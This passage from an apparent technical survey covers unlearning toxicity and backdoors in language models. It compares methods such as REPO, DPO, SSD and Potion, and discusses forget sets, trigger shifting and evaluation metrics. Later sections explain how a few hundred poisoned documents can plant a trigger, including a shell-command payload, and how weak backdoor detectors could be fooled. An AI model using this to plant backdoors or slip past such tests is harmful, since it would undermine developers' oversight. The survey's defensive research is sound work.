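Right after unlearning, REPO reduces toxicity only slightly more than DPO, but the gap widens with relearning. Relearning from ten examples undid 29 per cent of REPO's reduction and 46 per cent of DPO's on GPT-2 Medium, and 15 and 25 per cent on Gemma. Circuit Breakers, another method that works on internal representations, left GPT-2 Medium more toxic after relearning (0.678) than it had been originally. Fine-tuning on harmless examples barely changed REPO's score.

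REPO also resisted one attack better than DPO did. The attack searches for a string of text that makes the unlearned model's internal states resemble the original's. With such strings added to the prompts, GPT-2 Medium scored 0.208 after REPO and 0.660 after DPO. This is a demanding test because the attacker needs a copy of the original model. On Gemma, though, DPO resisted the attack fairly well, with a score of 0.269.

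Reducing toxicity seems to do little damage to a model's other abilities. On the smallest GPT-2, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 28.0 to 28.2, and Gemma's accuracy on MMLU stayed at about 42 per cent. However, these are small models without safety training, and a company's chatbot starts from a much lower rate of toxic output.

The scores are averages, so they can't be compared with results that use the most toxic of 25 continuations. The smallest GPT-2 scores 0.51 in both Gehman and colleagues' test and this one, but their figure is an expected maximum on ordinary prompts, while this one is an average on provocative prompts.

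All of REPO's toxicity scores come from Perspective, with no second classifier and no human raters. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues reply that REPO never trains on Perspective's scores, and that the changes they observed inside the model are stronger evidence than any classifier. The first point means that REPO didn't lower the scores by training against Perspective, but the outputs may still contain hate that Perspective misses. The internal changes can't show whether they do, because the researchers located those changes with toxic examples that a related kind of automatic classifier had helped to generate. Having a few people read several hundred of the continuations would be an inexpensive way to check.

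## Which text has to be forgotten to make a model less toxic?

A company that wants its chatbot to stop producing slurs has no obvious text to put in the forget set. A developer can at least search the training data for a phone number or a song, but abusive language appears in forum posts, novels and news reports about abuse, and a model can form a new insult from words it learned in all of them.

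### Looking for the documents responsible

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, tried to trace toxicity back to particular training examples. They trained Pythia-160M, a small model, on a billion tokens of web pages, then estimated how much each example had raised the probability of toxic continuations. Their method compares gradients, much like the experiment on unlisted email addresses, but corrects for the curvature of the loss. They then deleted the most influential examples and retrained the model from scratch. Deleting up to 10 per cent of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Deleting half lowered it by 33 per cent but raised perplexity by 21 per cent.

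The influence estimate was part of the problem. Influential documents often contained many ordinary tokens such as "the", and a single score for a long document can miss one abusive sentence. Coalson and colleagues therefore scored each token separately and subtracted its influence on harmless continuations. They then trained new models with a penalty for predicting the 2 per cent of tokens selected this way, rather than deleting them. This amounts to gradient ascent on those tokens during ordinary training.

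For the larger Pythia-1B, the table compares this with two filters that remove whole documents. It gives the toxicity probability over 25 continuations per prompt.

| Training data | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.591 | 0.848 | 0.335 |
| No documents with banned words | 0.448 | 0.637 | 0.260 |
| No documents that Detoxify scored above 0.25 | 0.357 | 0.513 | 0.201 |
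| Penalty on selected tokens | 0.065 | 0.101 | 0.029 |

Even after the stricter filter, one harmless prompt in five led to a toxic continuation, although Detoxify both selected the training data and scored the output. False alarms probably explain only part of this, because the model in the last row scored 0.029 on the same prompts. However, the penalty worsened perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2.

### What different forget sets teach

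Since nobody can list all the toxic text, unlearning methods work from a sample. What the model learns from the sample depends on how the sample differs from the text the model should keep. The last column below lists plausible side effects, not measured ones.

| Forget set | Typical text to keep | What the model might learn by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic sentences | Encyclopedia articles | To avoid casual writing |
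| Toxic versions of harmless texts | The harmless versions | To avoid swear words but not polite hate |
| The model's own toxic continuations | Ordinary text | To avoid only its most frequent insults |
| Toxic statements about one group | Ordinary text | To avoid mentioning the group |

The ParaDetox dataset pairs toxic sentences with neutral rewrites. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) used only the toxic half as the forget set, with Wikipedia text as the retain set. The two sets differ in subject and style as well as toxicity. To isolate toxicity, they trained simple classifiers called probes on the model's internal representations of human-labelled text. Each probe yields a direction that separates toxic from harmless text at one layer. Their forget loss is the squared component of a toxic sentence's representation along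 that direction, summed over nine layers. Training with this loss lowered toxicity by 6 to 24 per cent, compared with 2 to 3 per cent when they reused an objective designed for dangerous knowledge. The directions varied considerably between layers, which may be why an RMU-style change at one layer achieved so little.

Pairing toxic and non-toxic texts makes the comparison cleaner. REPO's 24,576 pairs come from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024). GPT-2 generated two continuations of each Wikipedia sentence, one normally and one while a toxicity probe steered it towards abuse. Both continuations have the same opening, so toxicity should be the main difference between them. However, the probe was trained on online comments and responds most strongly to swear words, so the pairs probably contain little of the politely worded hate found in ToxiGen.

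A developer can also have the model write the forget set, which avoids collecting offensive text and targets what that model tends to write. *Reveal and Release* (2025) tried this with Llama 3 8B. Coalson and colleagues wanted toxic examples for their influence estimates, but they gave up on using their model's own continuations because too few were toxic and those few were too similar.

Evidence from a related task supports this. *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025) trained models to rewrite toxic sentences politely. The human-written training data contained 390 different insults, and the model trained on it left only 34 different insults in its test output. All the models trained on machine-written toxic text did worse overall. A forget set with few kinds of insult could have a similar weakness, though unlearning is a different task from rewriting.

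### Splitting the forget set by target group

Kadhe, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Split, Unlearn, Merge*, divided toxic ToxiGen statements by the group they attack. Their method, SPUNGE, has three steps:

1. Make separate forget sets for statements about Mexicans, women, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people with physical disabilities.
2. Apply an unlearning method to five copies of the original model, one for each set.
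3. Merge the copies. Keep only the largest parameter changes in each, choose the dominant direction of change for each parameter, and average the changes that agree with it.

They measured the percentage of continuations that the ToxiGen classifier counted as toxic, with one greedy continuation per prompt.

| Model and method | Before unlearning | One forget set | Split by group |
|---|---|---|---|
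| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 20.48 | 14.61 | 9.89 |
| Zephyr-7B, task vectors | 20.48 | 5.65 | 3.88 |
| Llama-2-7B, task vectors | 15.95 | 4.26 | 2.96 |

Splitting removed nearly a third of the remaining toxicity in each case. Some of the gain on Zephyr may come from the training settings. With task vectors, Kadhe and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high for the smaller sets, and with RMU they trained for up to two passes. The Llama result is probably better evidence, since they report a single learning rate for it.

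They also tried splitting the forget set into implicit hate from ToxiGen and explicit abuse from online comments. Llama's toxicity on ToxiGen prompts fell to 8.42 per cent with a mixed set and 4.81 per cent with the split. But its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 15.01 before unlearning to 11.44 with the mixed set and 4.16 with the split. GSM8K is one of ten benchmarks, so their average fell by only about one point, from 56.29 to 55.23.

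None of the ten benchmarks tests whether the model still writes normally about the five groups. If every statement about Muslims in a forget set is hateful, a method can succeed by making the model less likely to mention Muslims. ToxiGen also contains harmless statements about the same groups, which would be a natural retain set.

### Filtering toxic text before training

Toxic text can also be removed before training, which produces the closest equivalent to a reference model retrained without it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) did this with models of 1.5 billion parameters. Stronger filtering made the models less likely to produce toxic text, but also worse at recognizing it. Performance on question answering also fell, by 0.7 per cent when the filter removed 5 per cent of the data and by 2.7 per cent when it removed 39 per cent.

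The study suggests that having less data may explain the drop in question answering. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing the *least* toxic 8 per cent improved the average by 1.7 per cent. The model trained without that text was also the best at recognizing toxicity on every dataset. Filters may also lower scores by removing useful text along with abuse. Books had more profane and toxic content than other sources, but also scored higher on quality.

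Developers can also rewrite toxic passages instead of deleting them. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) found that this made later models less toxic, but their answers to toxic prompts became shorter, and some were empty. Empty answers are never toxic, so testers should report how many a model gives.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further and added toxic text on purpose. They trained versions of Olmo-1B on the same amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then tried to make the models less toxic. One method was steering, which shifts the model's internal activations away from a toxicity direction as it generates text. The table gives Perspective toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

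| Training data and later treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Clean, DPO | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan, DPO | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
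| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |

The model trained with 4chan text was initially more toxic than the one trained without it, but less toxic after DPO or weak steering. Li and colleagues propose that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity with directions it also uses for other things, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those too. They argue that more examples give toxicity a more distinct direction. Consistent with this, probes detected toxicity more accurately in a model trained with 4chan text.

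The models in the last two rows are a useful comparison because their losses are similar. The 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, so its advantage is not general. Steering also worked less well once the share of 4chan text passed 10 per cent. The models were small, and a single classifier scored their toxicity. The best share for a large model could be quite different.

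### What this means for the retrained reference

These results make the retrained reference a poor target for toxicity. In Coalson and colleagues' experiment, the two filters produce references with toxicity probabilities of 0.448 and 0.357. An unlearned model that scored 0.40 would be less toxic than one reference and more toxic than the other. The model trained with a penalty was far less toxic than either, so matching a filtered model would be an unambitious goal.

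A filtered model may also be worse at recognizing abuse. An unlearned model that matched it in every respect would then be worse at this too, and a company may need that ability to moderate comments. The filtered model is still useful as a reference for the narrower purpose of measuring how much of the toxicity came from the documents the filter removed.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a model trained without text on a subject such as medicine can learn to refuse questions about it by detecting unfamiliar words. Toxicity is different because a model trained without toxic text has still seen most of the words in other contexts, so it has to recognize toxicity from how someone is using them.

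### What the retain set has to protect

Wikipedia text is a common retain set for toxicity, but it does little to preserve what a model knows about abuse. At least three abilities need protection.

To check whether unlearning has changed a model's ability to recognize abuse, a tester can ask it to classify human-labelled texts before and after. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* used Social Bias Frames, DynaHate and ToxiGen to test this kind of classification. The tester should count missed abuse and false alarms separately, because a model that labels every text harmless raises no false alarms but misses all the abuse.

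*Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) points out that a text can discuss a slur without being offensive. A teacher may ask what a slur means, or a lawyer may need a summary of a harassment case that quotes the messages. People should judge these answers for accuracy, because a toxicity classifier might penalize a correct quotation. The retain set could include court reports, dictionary entries and passages from novels.

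**Writing about minority groups.** According to the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), two studies from 2021 found that removing toxic training text also marginalized dialects and mentions of minority identities. A tester could make the same harmless request about different groups, such as asking for a short biography of a gay, Muslim or Mexican scientist, and compare how long and detailed the answers are and how often the model refuses. Measuring perplexity on African-American English text before and after unlearning would show whether the model had become worse at the dialect.

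The usual utility tests don't cover these abilities. Atil and colleagues, for example, measured retained ability only with MMLU.

### Is a bypassed behaviour forgotten?

Gehman and colleagues asked in 2020 whether further training could ever make a model fully forget toxic data. In 2024 Lee and colleagues examined what one kind of further training changes inside GPT-2 Medium. They concentrated on the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. Leaving out constants, a block adds the following to a token's representation x:

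sum over i of σ(x · kᵢ) × vᵢ

Each k is a key that determines when its paired value v takes effect, and σ is a function that stays close to zero unless x and the key match well. Each value makes certain words more likely. Lee and colleagues found values that promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's representation lowered average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305, which confirmed that it contributed to the toxicity.

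They then applied DPO with their pairs, and toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic keys and values hardly changed. Small changes across many earlier layers had shifted the representations so that they matched the toxic keys less often. When they made seven of these keys ten times larger, toxicity rose to 0.458, about where it had started, and perplexity stayed almost the same.

This may be good enough for a company whose customers can only type prompts, provided that unusual prompts don't bring the toxicity back. But it only suppresses the toxicity, and anyone with the weights can undo it. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues therefore don't count such methods as unlearning, though they do count their own method, REPO.

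But a toxicity direction inside a model does not prove that unlearning failed. Li and colleagues found one even in the model they had trained only on cleaned text, and a model probably needs something like it to recognize abuse. Coalson and colleagues' penalized model also had one, which held back toxic output. When they reversed it, every prompt they tested produced toxic text. How easily someone can turn the direction back into toxic output matters more than whether it exists, and Lee and colleagues tested this by enlarging the keys.

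Complete erasure could also make the model less able to tell a user which of two comments is abusive, because REPO aims to make toxic and harmless continuations look the same just before the final layer. Earlier layers might still preserve the difference. Perplexity and MMLU scores can't show whether the model can use it, but a classification test before and after REPO would.

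## How can one tell that a backdoor is gone?

A security team that knows the trigger can add it to a few hundred inputs and check whether the model still gives the planted answer. Even if it doesn't, the model may not have gone back to giving the right answer, and untested inputs may still set off the behaviour. The test still seems easier than measuring toxicity, because the team knows both the trigger and the behaviour to look for.

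### How a few altered examples plant a backdoor

Suppose a company trains a model to sort film reviews into positive and negative. An attacker takes the negative review "A cinematic disaster", adds the meaningless letters "cf" and changes the label to positive. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) use this example in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*.

Training lowers the loss on every review, including the altered one. The other words in that review suggest a negative label, so the model can fit the planted label only by giving "cf" a strong effect. Ordinary reviews hardly ever contain "cf", so they do little to weaken that effect, and the model still classifies reviews without "cf" as it did before.

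Planting a backdoor in a large language model doesn't take many altered examples either. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) trained models from scratch to write gibberish after a trigger. According to a summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 generally weren't. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. A behaviour more complicated than writing gibberish might take more documents.

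### Three scores

Studies of backdoor removal mostly report some of these scores:

- **Attack success rate** is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears.
- **Clean accuracy** is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right.
- **Triggered accuracy** is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model still gets right.

Clean accuracy can be used to check whether unlearning has damaged the model, but not whether the backdoor remains. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100 per cent of prompts with the trigger. Without the trigger, the perplexity of their output was indistinguishable from that of clean models.

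The attack success rate of a model with no backdoor can be above zero. In *MUBox*, a comparison of 23 unlearning methods for image classifiers, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) planted a backdoor that made a model assign any picture with a small patch to one particular class out of ten. A model retrained without the poisoned pictures still had an attack success rate of about 10 per cent, because a tenth of the test pictures belonged to that class.

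Chapagain and colleagues avoid this with the label flip rate, which counts only inputs that belong to some other class. This rate stays above zero even without a backdoor, because any classifier mislabels some inputs.

### How a trigger can shift to another wrong answer

Gradient ascent makes the planted answer less likely, but the probability it loses has to go somewhere. A classifier first gives each answer a score, then turns the scores into probabilities, so that a higher score means a higher probability. Let p be the current probability of an answer. One step of gradient ascent against the planted answer changes the scores as follows:

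planted answer: −(step size) × (1 − p)

any other answer: +(step size) × p

The score of each other answer therefore rises in proportion to its current probability. Suppose that, for some input with the trigger, a model gives the planted answer a probability of 0.90, a wrong answer 0.08 and the right answer 0.02. With a step size of 1, the planted answer's score falls by 0.10, the wrong answer's rises by 0.08 and the right answer's rises by only 0.02, so the wrong answer's lead over the right one keeps growing. The table follows the same rule in many small steps, assuming nothing else changes the scores.

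| Stage | Planted answer | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Early | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Later | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| End | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

If every test input behaved like this one, the attack success rate would fall from 100 per cent to zero, suggesting complete success, but triggered accuracy would stay at zero. The same procedure would have repaired the model if the right answer had started at a probability of 0.08 and the wrong one at 0.02. Gradient ascent does not favour the right answer, so the result depends on which alternative starts out more probable. Adding a retain loss on clean examples may help, but none of those examples pairs the trigger with the right answer.

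Zhao, Xie and colleagues named this problem trigger shifting in *Don't Shift the Trigger* (2026). They point out that with only two classes, lowering the probability of one is the same as raising the other's. This can look like a repair. Imagine 100 negative and 100 positive reviews, all containing a trigger that makes the model answer "positive":

| Model | Negative reviews called positive | Positive reviews called negative | Triggered accuracy |
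|---|---|---|---|
| With the backdoor | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| After trigger shifting | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| After a perfect repair | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The label flip rate uses only the negative reviews, so it gives the second and third models the same perfect score. Zhao and colleagues therefore add the trigger to test examples from every class, including the one the attacker chose.

### The same answer with and without the trigger

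A stronger test is whether adding the trigger changes the model's output. The model should give "A cinematic disaster" and "A cinematic disaster cf" the same label, whatever that label is. This rules out both the original attack and a trigger that now causes a different wrong answer. A model that calls every review positive would also pass, so the tester still has to check accuracy on reviews without the trigger.

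Chapagain and colleagues train directly for this. Their method, TICU, takes ordinary reviews, makes a copy of each with the trigger added, and minimizes

clean loss + 1.0 × difference in predictions + 0.1 × difference in representations + 0.05 × distance from the original parameters

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the reviews without the trigger. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the divergence for a pair is at most ε, adding the trigger can't change the probability of any answer by more than √(ε/2). With ε at 0.02, the limit is 0.10. This limit applies only to the pairs the developer measures, so it doesn't cover other triggers.

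They tested TICU on five models, three datasets and three kinds of trigger: rare words, a fixed phrase and an unusual sentence structure. Their main score is the gap in triggered accuracy between the unlearned model and one retrained on clean data. TICU beat the strongest rival method in 30 of the 45 combinations on this score, but in only 17 on label flip rate. The examples below are in per cent. RGA, Zhao and colleagues' own method, weakens gradient ascent as unlearning proceeds.

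| Model, data and trigger | Method | Label flip rate | Triggered accuracy | Retrained model's triggered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, film reviews, sentence structure | TICU | 20.0 | 79.4 | 79.0 |
| | NPO | 6.0 | 66.9 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2, film reviews, phrase | TICU | 6.4 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| | RGA | 3.3 | 91.4 | 94.0 |
| Mistral, news topics, sentence structure | TICU | 69.1 | 46.8 | 78.5 |
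| | RGA | 68.6 | 45.9 | 78.5 |

A developer who compared only label flip rates would choose NPO for the Llama model. But if half of the test reviews are negative and the planted answer is "positive", NPO's two scores imply that the model called about 60 per cent of the positive reviews negative, which is what trigger shifting would produce. Under the same assumptions, TICU's errors are spread almost evenly between the two classes, at 20 and 21 per cent. NPO's triggered accuracy varied widely over the three runs, so the shift was probably much worse in some than in others.

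The last column shows why triggered accuracy also needs a reference. Reviews are harder to classify when rewritten with a strange sentence structure, and even the retrained Llama model got only 79 per cent right, so an unlearned model that reaches 79 per cent has done as well as one could expect. In the Mistral example, both methods clearly failed.

TICU's results cover only text classification, where the list of possible answers is short. Chapagain and colleagues also did not test the repair separately with the true trigger, so the results reflect the whole process of finding suspicious examples, estimating the trigger and repairing the model.

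### Scoring generated text

A chatbot's reply has no single right label, so each planted behaviour needs its own detector. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours such as switching to French or writing "MY NAME IS BOB", each with a trigger of three unusual words. To test a model, they added a trigger to each of 1,000 passages of web text, had the model generate 25 more tokens with greedy decoding, and ran the matching detector.

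For models trained to write gibberish, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* counts an output as gibberish if its perplexity is above 100. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) studies triggers that make a model answer harmful requests, and counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. For planted refusals, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) counts explicit refusals of harmless requests. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has another language model judge how strongly a reply expresses the planted opinion.

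The last column below lists ways each detector could mislead a tester after unlearning. They follow from how the detectors work and are not measured error rates.

| Planted behaviour | Detector | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to French | Language identifier | A model that now switches to German passes |
| Writing a fixed sentence | Search for the exact text | A version with one changed letter passes |
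| Writing in capitals | Check that every letter is a capital | One small letter is enough to pass |
| Describing everything positively | Sentiment classifier | Ordinary cheerful text counts as an attack |
| Writing gibberish | Perplexity above 100 | One phrase repeated over and over passes |
| Answering harmful requests | No stock refusal phrase | Gibberish counts as an attack |
| Refusing harmless requests | Explicit refusal | An irrelevant answer passes |
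| Expressing a planted opinion | Language model as judge | A different judge may give a different score |

The first row shows another form of trigger shifting. A French detector would give an attack success rate of zero for a model that now answers in German, just as the label flip rate is zero for a review that moves to the other wrong label. Running all the detectors on every output would catch this shift but miss any behaviour for which nobody has built a detector, so a person should also read some of the replies.

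Detectors also need a baseline, and *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, reports the attack success rate both with and without the trigger. An even better comparison is to give the same prompts, trigger included, to a clean model, one that never had the backdoor. Three strange words in the middle of a paragraph might change any model's output, so the test should be whether the unlearned model reacts to them more than the clean model does.

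*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted a payload in models that write shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Models trained on clean data never produced the payload in any test. With a baseline of zero, even one appearance would be strong evidence of a backdoor. But after the later stages of training, the poisoned models did not produce it on ordinary prompts either, so testing without the trigger would reveal little about whether the backdoor was gone.

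Finding no planted output in 1,000 prompts doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. If the true rate were 0.3 per cent, 1,000 independent prompts would still produce no planted output about one time in twenty. Greedy decoding can hide more planted output, as it does for phone numbers.

### Other inputs can still lead to the planted answer

All these tests use the trigger the developer knows. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) asked whether inputs other than the trigger could produce the planted answer after a repair. They planted four kinds of backdoor in image classifiers and applied two published repair methods. The table gives the percentage of pictures that the repaired models assigned to the planted class. With ten classes, chance is about 10 per cent.

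| Repair method | With the original trigger | With other altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 9–21 | 74–87 |
| NAD | 8–10 | 63–85 |

The most direct form of unlearning trains the model on pictures that contain the trigger but have their correct labels. In tests on four kinds of backdoor, this lowered the original trigger's success rate to near chance for three of them, but other altered pictures often still activated the backdoor.

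Abad and colleagues conclude that removing a trigger can leave the backdoor in place. They may well be right, but small alterations tailored to a picture can mislead almost any image classifier, including one that has never had a backdoor. Abad and colleagues confirmed that the original triggers had no effect on clean models, but they did not report how often the same search for other inputs succeeded on those models. If that rate were also about 80 per cent, the result would be weak evidence of leftover backdoors. They argue that the altered pictures do use the backdoor, because the alterations change the model's internal representations in the same direction as the original trigger does.

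The experiments cover only image classifiers, and the alterations were specific to each picture. Text is harder to change without anyone noticing, so the figures don't transfer to language models. The basic concern still applies, because a low attack success rate for one phrase doesn't directly measure how the model responds to other phrases.

### What remains after unlearning the poisoned data

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods using every poisoned example as the forget set, though few real developers would have found them all. The tests covered a small image classifier and a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, and each method could use up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training.

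In one test, GPT-2 learned to give a planted verdict on film reviews that contained a chosen word, such as "Disney". In another, altered pictures made an image classifier mislabel particular test pictures. None of the methods tested removed either effect completely.

They also devised a poison that does no harm and serves only to test deletion. It works in four steps:

1. Pick some training examples, add a little random noise to each and keep a record of the noise. In a picture, this changes every pixel slightly.
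2. Train the model on the data with the noisy examples included.
3. Apply an unlearning method, with the noisy examples as the forget set.
4. For each of them, calculate how the model's loss would respond to small changes in the original, noise-free input, and check whether the answer lines up with the recorded noise.

The last step uses the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input. If n is the recorded noise and σ its standard deviation, the score is

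(g · n) / (σ × length of g)

A model that never trained on the noise is not systematically aligned with it, so its scores average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Training on the noise raises the average above zero. After perfect unlearning, scores for the recorded noise should look the same as scores for fresh noise not used in training.

The signal in a single example is weak. If the average is 0.4, a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of fresh noise would catch only 2.7 per cent of the recorded noise. But Pawelczyk and colleagues altered 1.5 per cent of 50,000 pictures, or 750, and an average of 0.4 over 750 examples is about 11 times what chance variation would typically produce. The test therefore needs only one trained model, whereas the most accurate membership tests can require hundreds.

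Most of the eight methods appeared to work well on the image classifier when judged by a standard membership test based on the model's loss. The noise test found remaining traces after every method, so an auditor using only the standard test would have passed models that had not fully lost the data. But a trace of harmless noise doesn't mean that a backdoor still works, so the developer also needs to measure the attack success rate and triggered accuracy.

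Whether unlearning worked depended on the kind of poison. Further training on the clean data worked fairly well against poison meant to lower the image classifier's overall accuracy. With 1,250 poisoned pictures, accuracy rose from 69.6 to 86.7 per cent, compared with 89.2 per cent for a retrained model. This method usually failed against targeted poison and noise. Gradient ascent reduced the effects of both on the image classifier but not on GPT-2.

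*MUBox* reports better results on simple backdoors. Most of its methods brought the attack success rate of the small patch close to the retrained model's 10 per cent with little loss of clean accuracy. One of them, SCRUB, failed completely against targeted poison in Pawelczyk and colleagues' study. These results are compatible, since a method that removes a visible patch may still fail against a subtler attack. *MUBox* reports only attack success and clean accuracy for this test, so it could have missed trigger shifting.

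Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures, both supported by experiments on much simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model's parameters further than the same number of ordinary examples, so undoing their effect takes more training. Poisoned examples also seem to move the parameters in directions that clean examples hardly affect. If so, no amount of further training on clean data would reverse that movement, and an unlearning method has to train on examples that contain the poison.

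Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, did this with CLIP, a larger model that relates pictures to text. They subtracted a task vector learned from 2,000 pictures with the trigger and the planted label. The attack success rate fell from 91–100 per cent to 2 per cent or less, and the model kept about 96 per cent of its clean accuracy on average. This fits the second explanation, but these results don't include triggered accuracy either, so we can't tell whether the model labelled the triggered pictures correctly afterwards.

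## How can a backdoor be unlearned when the trigger or the poisoned data is unknown?

A person who wants their phone number unlearned can tell the developer the number, and a songwriter can supply the lyrics. But an attacker hides both the poisoned documents and the trigger, so nobody can give the developer a complete forget set. The developer may find a few dozen suspicious documents in a random sample of the training data, or get a tip about one website. More poisoned documents probably remain, and the developer can't tell how many.

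If the poisoned documents found so far all contain the same odd phrase, that phrase is probably the trigger. The developer can then search the rest of the data for it, or write new examples in which ordinary text follows it. Both are harder if the trigger is a writing style or a sentence structure, and a developer who has found no poisoned documents can't identify the trigger this way.

### Retraining with some of the poison left in

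In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "corrective unlearning" for removing the effect of manipulated training data when the developer has identified only part of that data. They measure accuracy separately on the inputs that the manipulation affects and on all other inputs. For a backdoor, the first measure is triggered accuracy. They compare the results with those of a model retrained without any of the manipulated data. Researchers can produce this model in an experiment, but a developer who has identified only some of the manipulated data can't.

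Researchers tested unlearning with partly identified poisoned data on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They added a white patch to 500 of the pictures and labelled them all as one class. They then gave each unlearning method between 10 and 100 per cent of the altered pictures to unlearn. Retraining from scratch without the identified pictures, the ideal solution for a deletion request, did not help until more than 80 per cent of them were known. At 80 per cent, the 100 poisoned pictures that remained, 0.2 per cent of the data, were enough to teach the model the backdoor again. Methods that train on the remaining data failed for the same reason.

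When they instead swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, retraining helped a little more with every additional mistake found. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) attribute such differences to how regular the manipulation is. A trigger is highly regular because every poisoned picture has the same patch and the same wrong label, so a few leftover examples can teach the whole pattern. Random mislabeling is at the other extreme, and each leftover mistake mostly affects that one picture.

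The 80 per cent figure comes from image classifiers and shouldn't be treated as a general rule, though *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) cites it as the point below which existing methods degrade rapidly. For language models, the number of poisoned documents left may matter more than the share found. In training from scratch, 100 poisoned documents were generally too few to plant a backdoor. If the same is true of retraining, a developer would have to find about 900 of 1,000 poisoned documents to be fairly safe, or about 9,900 of 10,000.

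Goel and colleagues point out that using the known manipulated examples to find the others should be easy if the manipulation is simple and the known set is large. But they cite results from learning theory suggesting that it may be impossible with only a few examples of a well-hidden manipulation.

### Weakening the parameters that hold the trigger

One method in their comparison worked on the white patch even when it knew only 10 per cent of the poisoned pictures. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) does not train the model any further, so the undiscovered poison has no chance to teach the trigger again. It works in three steps:

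1. For each parameter, estimate its importance to the known poisoned examples, by measuring how strongly small changes to the parameter affect the model's error on them.
2. Estimate its importance to the whole training set in the same way.
3. If the first number exceeds the second by more than a chosen factor, shrink the parameter. In the simplest version, the method multiplies the parameter by the second number divided by the first.

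If the chosen factor is 10, a parameter 50 times as important to the poisoned pictures as to the data in general shrinks to a fiftieth of its value, while one five times as important stays the same. The training set still contains undiscovered poison, but this hardly affects the average importance over 50,000 pictures.

SSD depends on a small number of parameters holding most of the backdoor. This seems to be true of the white patch, for which Goel and colleagues found a few parameters with importance ratios of about 800. For the swapped cats and dogs, no ratio reached 200, and SSD did not help. Removing the patch backdoor with SSD also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, which had been 90.5 per cent, by about nine percentage points on average.

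*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) makes two changes to reduce this damage. It calculates importance in a way that produces fewer extreme ratios, so it picks fewer parameters by mistake. It also sets the strength automatically, starting low and increasing it until the model gives the planted label to only about a fifth as many of the known poisoned pictures as before. The target isn't zero because about a tenth of those pictures really belong to the planted class. Accuracy on the remaining training data would be a misleading guide, since a successful repair makes the model's predictions differ from the wrong labels still in that data.

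The table gives their averages for CIFAR-10 and a similar dataset with 100 classes. The second column shows triggered accuracy as a percentage of that achieved by a model retrained without any poison. This score is averaged over cases where the developer knows 10 to 100 per cent of the poison. The last column shows the same score when the developer knows only one poisoned picture.

| Method | Triggered accuracy, relative | Change in clean accuracy (points) | With one known example |
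|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 0.0 | 18.2 |
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.7 | 0.0 | 19.5 |
| SSD | 83.4 | −5.7 | 18.2 |
| Potion | 93.7 | −1.4 | 68.0 |

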